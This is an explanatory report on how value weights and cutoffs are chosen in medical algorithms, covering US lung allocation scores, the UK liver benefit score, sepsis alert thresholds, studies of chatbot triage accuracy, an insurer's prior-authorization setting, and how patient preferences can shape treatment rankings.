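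Some limits are less firm than they sound. According to ISHLT (2026), the international society of heart and lung transplant professionals, under federal transplant rules where a candidate lives or registers should have the minimum possible effect on access to an organ. "Minimum possible" is open to interpretation, and the recent dispute over donor lungs has been largely about how much effect it allows.

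### The US lung score

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets organ allocation policy for the United States. Lungs were the first organ it moved to "continuous distribution", as its proposal explained (OPTN, 2021). Earlier rules prioritized candidates within a fixed distance of the donor. Since March 2023, each candidate has received a single score for each available set of lungs, and distance is one part of that score. Weimer (2025), in *Evidence and Values in Continuous Distribution Design*, treats such scores as a mixture of evidence and values. Designers can use evidence to estimate how long a candidate is likely to live, but how much that should count is a value judgment.

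OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) gives the weights, as percentages of the maximum score, before and after an emergency change that took effect in May 2026.

| Component | What earns points | Before | From May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting-list survival | Low chance of surviving the next year without a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Post-transplant outcome | Long predicted survival in the five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
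| Candidate biology | Blood type, antibodies or height that rule out many donors (up to a third of the points each) | 15 | 14.17 |
| Patient access | Being under 18 (20 points, now 18.89) or having donated an organ (5, now 4.72) | 25 | 23.61 |
| Placement efficiency | Short distance between donor and transplant hospital | 10 | 15 |

Because all the factors are added into one total, the weights determine how much of one factor offsets another. Each additional year of predicted survival after the transplant now adds 4.72 points, the same as having once donated an organ. Being under 18 adds as much as four additional years of predicted survival.

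The weights give only part of the picture, because OPTN also has to decide how quickly points build up within each component. The formula for waiting-list survival is

points = 23.61 × (25^(1 − d/365) − 1) ÷ 24

where d is the number of days, out of the next 365, that the model predicts the candidate will live without a transplant. Take two candidates whose predictions each worsen by 36.5 days. If the first drops from 365 days to 328.5, she gains about 0.4 points. If the second drops from 36.5 days to zero, he gains 6.8. The curve concentrates priority on people who are close to death. Points for survival after a transplant, by contrast, rise in a straight line. Urgency and outcome have equal weights on paper, but a small change in prognosis can matter eighteen times as much for one candidate as for another.

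### How OPTN asked people for weights

The United Network for Organ Sharing, the contractor that ran the organ allocation system, wanted to separate clinical decisions from ethical ones. One of the two methods it describes is revealed preference analysis. Its staff used thousands of past match runs, the ranked lists of candidates for each donor, to model the priorities that the existing policy implied, whether or not anyone had intended them.

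In the other method, the analytic hierarchy process, people compare goals two at a time. Suppose a respondent says that urgency matters twice as much as outcome, and outcome three times as much as efficiency. The weights are then in the ratio 6 to 3 to 1, or 60%, 30% and 10%. If they also say that urgency matters only four times as much as efficiency, the answers conflict, and the method calculates the weights that best fit all three.

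OPTN ran this exercise alongside a public comment period from August to October 2020. Nearly 200 people took part, of whom 44% were transplant hospital professionals, 31% were patients and 9% worked for organizations that recover organs (OPTN, 2020). Less than a week after first seeing the results, the Lung Transplantation Committee compared them with its own answers and with the old policy. OPTN (2020) reports a large gap between proximity's role in the old policy and the priority people gave to efficient placement. The committee then prepared to take the exercise again.

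The final weights reflected more than an average of the answers. As Valapour describes the process, the preference work settled the weights for candidate biology and patient access, but the committee wanted more analysis of how different weights for urgency, survival and efficiency would affect patients. The committee was right to ask for this, because a person can say that urgency matters twice as much as outcome without knowing how many people would live or die as a result, and the comparisons alone don't provide that information.

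People with blood type O can receive lungs only from type O donors, whose lungs are compatible with nearly everyone. The new score removed the old preference for giving organs to recipients of the same blood type. Neeraj Sinha, in a comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, writes that transplants for type O candidates fell unexpectedly after the launch because the modeling had underestimated the effect of removing this preference. OPTN raised the points for type O candidates in September 2023.

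### The emergency change to the lung weights

In October 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration, the federal agency that oversees OPTN, reported that more lungs were going to people out of the official order, and that the rise coincided with the new score. If the staff who place organs skip down the list, the weights in any published formula no longer describe who gets a transplant, which is a serious problem. The staff may have a good reason, since offering lungs to many distant hospitals takes time and the organs do not last long.

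OPTN's board responded by voting 30 to 2 to raise the weight on placement efficiency by five percentage points and reduce the other weights in proportion (OPTN, 2025). The Lung Transplantation Committee had unanimously expressed discomfort with changing the score at that time, partly because out-of-order allocation was already falling. It advised, by nine votes to none with three abstentions, that if the board had to act, a 15% weight with a new distance scale would be the most responsible choice. The committee's limited modeling associated weights above 15% with more deaths on the waiting list. At 15%, the new scale avoided most of the harm to children and candidates with type O blood, but short candidates remained especially exposed to harm.

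The new distance scale changed scores more than the five points that most of the public argument has been about. Under the old scales, a candidate 1,000 nautical miles from the donor had about 1.3 points fewer than one 400 miles away. Raising the weight to 15% on the same scales would have widened that gap to about 1.9 points, but on the new scale it is 9. A candidate who is likely to live only about 100 days of the coming year gets that many points from the waiting-list component. Within 400 miles the change was small, so the burden falls mainly on candidates whose hospitals have few donors nearby.

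A study from Cleveland Clinic and Case Western Reserve University fits this pattern. RT, a trade magazine for respiratory therapists, reports that the researchers analyzed 3,917 adult candidates at 61 transplant centers. Before the new rules, centers in the West had 30% fewer available donors than those in the Midwest, after adjusting for distance. The new rules reduced availability in every region and widened the differences between regions. Of the candidates who had ranked in the top ten for a donor, 23.9% dropped out, and type O candidates fared worst. Any change in weights reorders the list, so the 23.9% doesn't measure how many people were harmed. The study modeled the rankings and did not observe deaths under the new rules.

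ISHLT "strongly" opposes the change. Its main objection is that lung allocation out of order had returned to its earlier level by the time the board voted, and OPTN had not shown that the old weights caused the problem or that the new ones would solve it. It also objects that OPTN put the change into effect before finishing modeling the committee had requested. Two doctors who direct the lung program at Tampa General Hospital warned in public comments that the change would add to the disadvantage of older patients with scarred lungs, who already lose points for shorter predicted survival. They added that hospitals unwilling to travel for organs can already screen out distant offers.

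Public comment opened only after the weights had changed and ran from May 20 to July 3, 2026 (OPTN, 2026). The change expires after twelve months unless the board makes it permanent.

### The UK liver score and its five-year horizon

The UK has used a national score for most livers from donors who die of brain death since March 2018. The stated purpose in NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* is to give each liver to the patient most likely to benefit from it, which should increase the years of life gained and reduce deaths on the waiting list. The Transplant Benefit Score puts that aim into a formula:

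benefit = predicted years alive with this liver − predicted years alive without it

Both predictions stop at five years, which puts younger patients at a disadvantage. Take a hypothetical woman of 30 who would live three years without a transplant and 40 with one, and a man of 65 who would live two years without and 12 with. Over their whole lives, she would gain 37 years and he would gain 10. Over five years, she gains 2 (5 − 3) and he gains 3 (5 − 2), so he comes first. Most recipients live at least five years after a liver transplant, so predicted survival with a transplant differs little between patients, and predicted survival without one largely decides the order. Young patients tend to have longer predicted survival without a transplant, which lowers their score.

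Some people defend a short horizon because predictions for 20 or 30 years ahead would be little more than guesses, and because a score that counted whole lifetimes would leave many people over 60 with almost no chance. But choosing five years still means deciding how much the rest of a young person's life should count.

The scheme uses separate models for patients with and without liver cancer. A patient with a small tumor may have a liver that still works fairly well, so a prediction of death on the waiting list can make the need for a transplant look low. The danger is often that the tumor will grow until a transplant is no longer worthwhile and the patient has to leave the list. A survival model can miss that lost chance, so the choice of what to predict matters even when the formula's aim seems beyond dispute.

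Outside researchers found that the UK's liver allocation algorithm produced results that were hard to defend. Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023) argued for transparency in a letter to The Lancet, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*. In *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues argue that some younger patients seem unable to get a liver however ill they become. The BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported that younger patients waited an average of 156 days longer than those over 60.

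NHS Blood and Transplant told the BBC that difficult decisions have to be made and that the system is saving lives, and some evidence supports this. Livers did move from younger to older patients after 2018, but death rates on the waiting list became more equal across ages and short-term deaths on the list fell. If young patients can wait longer with no greater risk of dying, a longer wait alone does not prove that the score treats them unfairly. It is harder to decide whether equal risks are the right aim when a death at 30 loses so many more years of life than a death at 65, particularly in a scheme that is supposed to increase life-years.

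Figures for the whole list are less impressive. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that between 6% and 12% of adult non-emergency patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, depending on the year, compared with 10% to 11% before the scheme. Survival one year after a transplant did not change significantly. The pandemic disrupted several of those years, so the comparison is rough. The mix of recipients by age and by disease changed by more than chance would explain.

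NHS Blood and Transplant updated the estimates behind the score's predictions in October 2022. In May 2023 it set one factor, whether the patient was already in hospital, to zero in the models for patients without cancer. The factor was statistically significant, so the organisation decided that it shouldn't affect who gets a liver even though it helped predict survival. One good reason to leave it out would be that admission can depend on a hospital's habits as well as on how ill the patient is.

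The scheme also has something close to a firm limit, because it reserves a share of livers for patients whose need the benefit score measures badly. These patients have conditions, such as unbearable itching, that ruin their lives without much affecting predicted survival, so they would rarely be offered a liver on their score alone. The scheme therefore sends about 10% of the livers that reach its non-emergency stage, chosen at random, to a separate pathway for them. In the first 90 months, excluding the early pandemic, 491 of 4,910 livers went there.

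The benefit score was still in use when the review's data ended in September 2025. Later that autumn, NHS Blood and Transplant statisticians were still helping to evaluate and make changes after a formal review, "to make sure that no patients are disadvantaged". More livers may do as much for young patients as a better formula. NICE's *New machines that keep donor livers alive outside the body* (2026) announced draft guidance supporting devices that most UK transplant centres already use with local charity funding, and found their cost-effectiveness well within its usual range. By saving livers that would otherwise be wasted, these machines push the Pareto frontier outward, while changing the weights can only move a centre along it.

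### Does publishing the weights make them legitimate?

Publishing a formula lets people test and challenge it. The Cleveland Clinic researchers could test the new lung weights because OPTN had published them, and patients could object to a specific five points. Frances Walter's lawyers had no published formula to examine when her insurer stopped paying for her nursing home. But publishing a formula doesn't guarantee that the software follows it. In September 2019, an update to the UK's kidney and pancreas schemes accidentally introduced an untested change into the liver scheme, which altered which patients appeared on the lists for eight days. A detailed account of how the statisticians had built the liver score, which NHS Blood and Transplant notes in its own papers, appeared in the *Journal of Hepatology* about six years after the scheme began.

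Legitimacy also depends on who chose the weights. Patients made up 31% of participants in the lung exercise, or about 60 people nationwide. An exercise attached to a public comment period mostly attracts people who already follow transplant policy. It is unlikely to reach a patient whose doctor never referred her for a transplant, and it cannot reach anyone who died waiting. Families who donate organs also have a stake, as do people who may need a lung in ten years. A larger turnout would not fix this by itself. The Lung Transplant Foundation says that nearly 350 people used its website to comment on the 2025 change, with the help of a letter template that took one minute. Their objections deserve answers, but people who comment through an organized campaign are not a random sample, and neither were the participants in the 2020 exercise.

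Another difficulty is that averaging can give little influence to the people who know most about a problem. Suppose 95 of 100 respondents would give 2% of the points to candidates whose height makes matching hard, and the five who are unusually short would give 30%. The mean is 3.4% and the median is 2%. Averaging can also produce weights that nobody chose. If half the respondents favor 80% for urgency and 20% for outcome, and the other half favor the reverse, the average is an even split.

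The lung score favors minorities more than this example might suggest. It gives large shares to children and to candidates who are hard to match, though most of the people who set the weights presumably belonged to neither group. People asked to design a fair system do not vote only for themselves. But a weight protects a group only weakly once it has been set. When the board needed five points for efficiency, it cut every other component by the same proportion. This seemingly neutral change reduced the points for blood type O, which OPTN had raised two years earlier to correct a known harm. Sinha proposed taking the five points from the children's share instead, which would have moved the loss to another minority.

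A firm limit would protect such groups better. For example, OPTN could require that the transplant rate for any blood type or height group never fall below a stated fraction of the overall rate, and let the board adjust the weights freely within that limit. Somebody would have to set the fraction, and protecting one group would leave fewer organs for others. But the public can more easily judge how much worse short people's chances may be than how important biology is relative to efficiency. To get a fair answer, OPTN would need to ask a random sample of the public, with extra places for the groups most at risk, and show them the simulated deaths and transplants under each option before changing anything.

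## Setting the cutoff for triage and review

Organ allocation ranks patients, but many other clinical systems use a cutoff to turn a prediction into a yes or no. Lowering the cutoff catches more true cases but also causes more false alarms, so anyone who picks a cutoff is also deciding, perhaps without realizing it, how many false alarms to accept for each additional true case.

### The price a cutoff implies

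Take a hospital that wants to alert a nurse when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Let B be the benefit of acting on a true case and C the harm of acting needlessly. If the patient's probability of sepsis is q, an alert brings an expected benefit of q × B and an expected harm of (1 − q) × C. The alert is worthwhile when the benefit is larger, which after rearranging means

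q > C ÷ (B + C)

The right-hand side is the cutoff probability, p. If catching a case does 19 times as much good as a false alarm does harm, p is 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. If it does nine times as much good, p is 10%. Working backwards, a hospital that alerts at 5% is treating one caught case as worth 19 false alarms, and its nurses and doctors can discuss whether that is about right.

A cutoff that nobody has checked can be far from a reasonable value. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (2026) describes software that predicts whether a hospital patient will deteriorate within 12 hours. Its developers discovered that nobody had derived their alert cutoff of 0.72. If the score is calibrated, using that cutoff means treating a false alarm as more than two and a half times as harmful as catching a deteriorating patient is beneficial, which hardly any doctor would accept.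 At that cutoff, the software caught 12.9% of the stays in which patients deteriorated. The developers now derive the cutoff from data and store it with the model. The derived value was 0.153.

The rule works only if the score is a true probability. Many products give a number from 0 to 100 that isn't a probability, so a hospital first has to check how often its own patients with a given score turned out to be ill.

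### Comparing settings by net benefit

Once a hospital has chosen p, it can compare settings, or rival models, with a single number:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

TP is the number of true positives (ill patients the model flags), FP is the number of false positives, and n is the number of patients. The fraction p/(1 − p) equals C ÷ B, so it converts false positives into the same unit as true positives.

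Suppose 50 of 1,000 hypothetical patients are ill, and the hospital can run the same model at either of two settings.

| Option | Ill patients found | False alarms | Net benefit at p = 5% | Net benefit at p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting 1 | 45 | 300 | 0.029 | 0.012 |
| Setting 2 | 30 | 60 | 0.027 | 0.023 |
| Alert for everyone | 50 | 950 | 0 | −0.056 |

The first entry is 0.045 − 0.3 × (0.05 ÷ 0.95), or 0.029. At p = 5%, setting 1 is therefore as good as finding 29 ill patients per 1,000 with no false alarms. Setting 1 is better than setting 2 at p = 5%, but worse at p = 10%.

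Setting 1 finds 15 more ill patients than setting 2 but raises 240 more false alarms, or 16 for each extra patient found. A hospital should choose setting 1 if it would accept more than 16 false alarms to find one more ill patient, and setting 2 otherwise.

### Whose harm counts

A needless sepsis alert can harm several people. The patient may get unnecessary blood tests and antibiotics, a nurse loses time, and a payer may receive a bill. Suppose the benefit of catching a case is 100 units and the harm to the patient from a false alarm is 2. The cutoff is 2 ÷ (100 + 2), or about 2%. If the hospital adds 4 units of harm for the nurse's time, the cutoff rises to 5.7%. If it also adds 9 for the payer's bill, the cutoff rises to 13%. A patient with a 10% risk of sepsis therefore gets an alert under the first two definitions of harm but not the third.

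Researchers disagree about which harms of over-triage to count. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, treat under-triage (rating a patient as less urgent than they are) as the more serious risk because it can delay life-saving treatment, while over-triage mainly increases the use of health care. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (2026), a review of triage in emergency and acute care, adds that over-triage worsens crowding, which harms other patients. If so, C is higher in a crowded emergency department than in a quiet one, and the same cutoff will not suit both.

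The time nurses spend on false alarms affects patients as well as the hospital's wage bill. A nurse who has answered 20 false alarms in a shift may be slower to answer the next alarm, and that patient may have sepsis. The formula gives every false alarm the same weight, so it understates the harm when alarms are frequent. C can also include the payer's bill, since money is limited, but the hospital should list it separately so that others can see and dispute it.

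### Epic's sepsis alerts

Epic Systems, the largest US supplier of electronic health records, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model gives each patient a new score every 15 minutes. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them.

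At a cutoff of 6, the model flagged 18% of hospitalized patients but missed 1,709 sepsis cases, and its sensitivity (the share of true cases it caught) was 33%. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, and doctors were already treating most of those. The model identified just 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 patients it flagged. Healthcare Innovation, a trade publication, reports that if staff had rechecked patients each time the score passed 6, they would have had to evaluate 109 patients to find one with sepsis in the next four hours.

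Epic replied that Michigan had chosen a low cutoff, which would be expected to cause more false alarms. It also cited a smaller study at a South Carolina health system that linked the software to a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. Epic had a point about the false alarms, but a higher cutoff cannot catch anyone a lower one misses, so raising it would have left all 1,709 patients undetected and probably missed others.

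Part of the dispute was about what the model was trained to predict. Karandeep Singh, who helped lead the study, explained that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognize and when. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports the researchers' view that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition with little clinical meaning.

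In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can tune on their own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems and found that the new version beat the original at every site and every cutoff. But to catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed a cutoff of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. If Michigan had used Emory's cutoff, it would have missed many more patients. Even with a cutoff suited to each site, staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours. In August 2025 more than 100 health care organizations were still using the first version.

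Some hospitals may want to set the cutoff purely statistically, for example by choosing the one that best balances sensitivity against specificity, the share of patients without sepsis whom the model does not flag. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version silently on 198,494 hospital visits in the Mass General Brigham system in Massachusetts. The best balance came at a cutoff of 9, which caught 82.4% of cases and flagged 21.2% of all visits. For patients admitted through the emergency department, it came at 18.

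Balancing sensitivity and specificity in this way still sets how many false alarms a caught case is worth. The usual form of the method picks the cutoff with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, which is algebraically the same as maximizing net benefit with p equal to the share of patients who are ill. That share was 2.9% across all the visits, so a caught case counted as much as about 33 false alarms. Among patients admitted through the emergency department the share was 10%, so a caught case counted as much as nine. The hospital presumably had not decided that catching sepsis was worth less in the second group.

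Dutta and colleagues also calculated net benefit across a range of values of p and found the model useful only at low values, which give false alarms little weight. B, the benefit of a correct alert, is even harder to estimate. A hospital can count its false alarms within a week, but it may not know how much good a correct alert does. Dutta and colleagues found only one study suggesting that alerts from Epic's model improved patients' outcomes, and it was a before-and-after comparison with a high risk of bias.

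Rules about repeat alerts matter as well. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version at three Massachusetts hospitals, using Epic's recommended starting cutoff of 25. The model produced six false alerts for every true one when each hospitalization was counted once, and 24 when predictions were counted hour by hour, as staff would experience them.

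Many hospitals mute alerts for some hours after a patient's first one, and Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend this. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the model was barely better than chance at predicting which patients would soon develop sepsis. They think early false alarms caused later, correct ones for the same patients to be muted. Their model had not been tuned to local records, and muting might reduce a tuned model's accuracy less, but a hospital should still test its muting rule together with its cutoff.

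### Triage by chatbot

A chatbot that tells people how soon to see a doctor also has cutoffs between levels of urgency. Usually nobody has set them as numbers, so researchers have to infer them from the chatbot's answers.

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched for consumers in January 2026. They wrote 60 cases and varied details such as the patient's race and sex to obtain 960 answers. Each answer recommended one of four levels of care, from staying at home to going to the emergency department now. In 33 of 64 answers about emergencies, ChatGPT Health told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In 83 of 128 answers about patients who could have stayed at home, it recommended more care than they needed. The 64 emergency answers came from only four cases, about asthma and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33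 errors. In a separate test on textbook emergencies such as stroke, the chatbot made no such errors.

The borderline cases give a better idea of the cutoff. For some of them, the doctors who set the correct answers accepted either the emergency department or a visit within 24 to 48 hours. ChatGPT Health chose the later visit 72.7% of the time. None of those answers counts as an error, but they suggest that it recommends the emergency department only when there is a good deal of evidence for going. There may be good reasons for a cutoff like this, including crowding in emergency departments. If OpenAI intended it, patients would benefit from knowing.

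An OpenAI spokesperson said the study did not represent how people use ChatGPT, according to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested a similar objection on six other models in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. On the same four emergency cases, the models under-triaged 17% of the time with the original exam-style prompt, and 50% of the time when the messages were written as a patient might write them and the models answered in ordinary prose. The rate was 21% when the researchers sent the same patient-style messages but asked for a single-letter answer.

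The measured under-triage persisted in more natural conversation, although OpenAI's reply might lead readers to expect otherwise. But every prose answer counted as under-triage had advised same-day care, which the graders placed in the 24-to-48-hour category. Many answers also told patients to seek more urgent care if they noticed particular signs, advice that a four-level scale cannot record. The graders had to decide for themselves how to separate "today" from "now", and the measured error rate depended heavily on that decision.

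Chatbots showed the opposite pattern in psychiatric cases. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbots under-triaged 5.5% of emergencies, while 763 of their 786 errors were recommendations that were too urgent. For patients who needed an assessment within a week, the chatbots chose the right level only 19.6% of the time. A system with a very low cutoff behaves this way. Such a cutoff may be the right policy for someone who is suicidal, but it could fill crisis services with people who can safely wait a few days.

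Measuring both under-triage and over-triage also helps distinguish a badly placed cutoff from a weaker model. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) compared three chatbots on respiratory cases. Grok 4.1 under-triaged more often than ChatGPT-5.5 and over-triaged slightly more often, so making it more cautious would reduce the gap in under-triage while widening the gap in over-triage. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (2026), a systematic review, covers tools that patients use before seeing a family doctor.

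| System | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | 51.6% of answers to emergencies | 64.8% of answers to non-urgent cases |
| 15 chatbots, psychiatric cases | 5.5% of answers to emergencies | About 46% of all answers |
| ChatGPT-5.5, respiratory cases | 4.7% of all answers | 5.3% of all answers |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, respiratory cases | 9.3% of all answers | 6.7% of all answers |
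| Grok 4.1, respiratory cases | 13.3% of all answers | 7.3% of all answers |
| AI triage tools in primary care | 2% to 17.2%, depending on the study | 8% to 29%, depending on the study |

The rows can't be ranked against each other, because the studies used different cases and counted errors differently. Even within the primary care review, the lowest under-triage rate may reflect a narrower definition of the term. No study in that review reported a serious adverse event attributed to AI triage.

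### EviCore's adjustable setting

A lower cutoff usually gives more people care sooner in triage, but it can have the opposite effect in an insurer's review. EviCore, owned by the insurer Cigna, decides prior authorization requests for health plans that cover about 100 million people. In October 2024, ProPublica and the Capitol Forum reported, mainly from internal documents and interviews with former employees, that EviCore could adjust a setting some insiders called "the dial".

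When a doctor's office submits a request, an algorithm estimates the chance that EviCore will approve it. If the estimate is high enough, the software approves the request automatically. The software cannot deny requests. All others go to nurses and doctors, who compare them with the company's guidelines, and only a doctor can issue a final denial. Former employees said that EviCore could send reviewers every request with less than a 95% chance of approval if it wanted more denials, or only those below 75% if it wanted fewer.

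A 95% threshold sends a request to review when its chance of denial exceeds 5%, which implies that one denial is worth 19 reviews that end in approval. At a 75% threshold, the ratio is three to one. Suppose 400 of 1,000 hypothetical requests score between 75% and 95%, with an average of 85%. If the estimates are right, raising the threshold from 75% to 95% sends those 400 to review and produces about 60 more denials, with no change in the guidelines, patients or model.

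For the company, C is mostly the reviewer's time, and one former EviCore doctor said her supervisor required at least 15 decisions an hour. Reviews that end in approval also burden patients by delaying their scans, but the company can leave that burden out of its calculation. B has a problem too, because the score predicts EviCore's decision rather than whether the patient needs the care, so mistaken denials count as successes along with correct ones.

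Even specialists can disagree about whether a test is appropriate. EviCore twice refused a heart catheter examination for Little John Cupp, a 61-year-old former welder in Ohio who was short of breath. He died of cardiac arrest in March 2022, the day after having a cheaper test that EviCore had approved. ProPublica consulted four cardiology experts. Three considered the catheter examination appropriate, and the fourth would have started with the cheaper test.

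According to the former employees, some insurers paid EviCore a flat rate, while others used risk contracts. Under these, EviCore became responsible for paying claims and kept or shared whatever it saved. One said that Aetna and Cigna had asked for "high touch" plans, which sent more cases to review. Several said that when EviCore wasn't saving enough to justify its contracts, it also adjusted the algorithm without telling clients. It could also turn the setting down if doctors or employers complained about denials.

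Cigna, replying for EviCore, said that the company used algorithms "ONLY to accelerate approval of appropriate care" and to reduce paperwork. It said that staff who develop algorithms and negotiate contracts work separately from reviewers, and that lower spending reduces patients' bills and limits premium increases. EviCore also said that it bases decisions solely on its guidelines and applies them the same way for every client. Even if that is true, the cutoff still determines how many requests reviewers compare with the guidelines.

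Reviewing more requests could reduce waste and spare patients injury from unneeded procedures. Insurers cite studies that found 20% to 45% of some treatments wasteful or ineffective. Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, told ProPublica that raising or lowering the number of reviews did not appear to break any standard, but he questioned whether a company paid to reduce claims would evaluate requests objectively, as the law requires.

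Review also leads doctors to make fewer requests. When EviCore reviewed heart scans for Vermont's Medicaid program, requests fell by 38% in a little over a year. The company attributes such declines to doctors ordering fewer inappropriate tests once they know someone is checking. Doctors say the process also discourages legitimate requests. A count of denials cannot show who is right. To know the full effect of its cutoff, an insurer would have to examine what happened to patients whose doctors stopped requesting tests.

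### What to record when someone sets or changes a cutoff

A record should let an outsider work out the price and see who chose it. For setting 1 in the example above, it might look like this:

| What to record | Hypothetical entry |
|---|---|
| Action and scope | A score of 18 or more alerts the nurse on adult wards; the software mutes repeats for two hours |
| Model | Version 2, tuned on this hospital's records from last year |
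| Price | p = 5%, so one caught case counts as much as 19 false alarms |
| Harms included in C | Unneeded tests and antibiotics, nurses' time; the payer's bill is excluded |
| Expected results | Per 1,000 patients, 45 of 50 cases found and 300 false alarms, with separate figures by age, sex and race |
| Alternative considered | Setting 2, with 15 fewer cases found and 240 fewer false alarms |
| Who decided, and why | Sepsis committee, including two ward nurses and a former patient, after a review of missed cases |
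| Who gains financially | Nobody on the committee; the vendor's fee is fixed |
| Next check | In six months, or sooner if the software, the patients or the staffing changes |

The last entry matters because a cutoff can become unsuitable even if no one changes it. When COVID-19 arrived, sepsis alerts spiked across 24 US hospitals, according to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. Staff who had agreed to a certain number of false alarms may have faced far more when they had the least time to handle them.

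For an insurer or its contractor, the reason for a change is the most important entry. Sending more requests to review is a sensible response when an audit finds that the software has been approving harmful or useless scans, but not when savings have fallen short of what the company promised a client. The company could move the threshold from 75% to 95% in either case, and without a written reason a regulator could not easily tell which had happened.

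## Leaving room for the patient's own values

A hospital committee can reasonably decide how many false alarms to accept for each case of sepsis caught, because the same nurses answer all the alarms. It has much less standing to decide how much a lasting side effect matters to the person who will live with it. A system that gives side effects the same weight for every patient can improve health on average while steering some patients toward treatment they would have refused.

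### One recommendation for patients who differ

Take a hypothetical patient with a slow-growing tumor who can have surgery or regular monitoring.

| Option | Chance of survival | Chance of a lasting side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 90% | 40% |
| Monitoring | 87% | 10% |

Let w be how bad the side effect is for this patient, as a share of how bad death would be. It is roughly the risk of death she would accept to be rid of the side effect. The options then score

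surgery = 0.90 − 0.40w

monitoring = 0.87 − 0.10w

Surgery and monitoring tie when 0.30w = 0.03, so w = 0.10. Surgery is better for patients whose w is lower than that, and monitoring is better for those whose w is higher. Software that recommends surgery to everyone because more people survive it is therefore wrong for every patient with w above 0.10.

Using the average patient's weight can still lead to the wrong recommendation for many patients. Suppose 70 of 100 patients put w at 0.05 and 30 put it at 0.30. The average is 0.125, so the software would recommend monitoring to all 100, although surgery suits 70 of them better. Monitoring has the best total score of any single recommendation, because the 30 would lose more in total from surgery than the 70 lose from monitoring. The software can avoid both losses only if each patient is asked for their own weight.

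The line also depends on the medical evidence. If the true difference in survival were one percentage point, the options would tie at about 0.03. If it were five points, they would tie at about 0.17. A patient near the line needs to know how certain the survival figures are.

### Three ways to specify autonomy

A designer can treat autonomy as a weight, a firm limit or an input. As a weight, it adds points to any option the patient wants:

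score = expected health benefit + a × agreement with the patient's wishes

If a, the weight on the patient's preference, is 0.05, the software will override a refusal whenever the expected health benefit of treatment is more than 0.05. That is unacceptable for surgery, which a competent adult may refuse however much it would help. A weight is better suited to minor preferences, such as which of two nearby clinics a patient prefers.

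If autonomy is a firm limit, the software can choose only among options the patient has agreed to. Consent and refusal work this way. A right of appeal is a firm limit on procedure, because no decision is final until the patient has had a chance to contest it. These limits protect patients from care they don't want, but do little for those whose preferred option the software doesn't rank highly.

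If the software treats autonomy as an input, the patient supplies w and the software uses it to rank the options. A patient with w at 0.30 would see monitoring ranked first. If the software instead treated autonomy as a firm limit, it would recommend surgery, and she could only turn it down afterwards.

*Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents* (Bisson, Voelker and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder, fictional case. An AI agent manages the care of a 67-year-old whose pancreatic cancer has spread and resisted two rounds of treatment. The patient wants aggressive treatment whatever the prognosis. The agent calculates that a third round would add little time and a lot of toxicity, and it recommends palliative care, which aims at comfort. In another version, the agent gives the treatment, and the patient deteriorates quickly and dies.

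A firm limit on refusal cannot help here, because the patient is asking for treatment. If the system used the patient's own weights, it might rank the third round first, but a doctor could still decline to give a drug that is likely to do harm, and a payer could decline to spend scarce money on it. Patients can decide what is best for them, but that does not oblige others to provide it. A payer that refuses because of cost should say so and not record that the patient is better off without the drug.

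### McDougall's argument for value-flexible AI

In 2019 Rosalind McDougall, a bioethicist at the University of Melbourne, argued that software for recommending treatment should be able to work with each patient's values. Her example was IBM's Watson for Oncology. Specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York had trained it, and it drew on more than 300 medical journals. It read a patient's record and sorted the possible treatments into green (recommended), amber (worth considering) and red (not recommended). Her argument runs as follows:

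1. The best treatment depends on the patient's values as well as on clinical facts. Of two people with the same terminal illness, one may choose comfort and the other more chemotherapy.
2. Respect for autonomy therefore requires the patient's values to shape the ranking itself. It is too late to bring them in as a reaction to a finished list.
3. Watson ranked treatments by a single value, long life, for every patient.
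4. It did nothing to make doctors and patients notice that the ranking depended on a value, so they might take the top option for the right answer.

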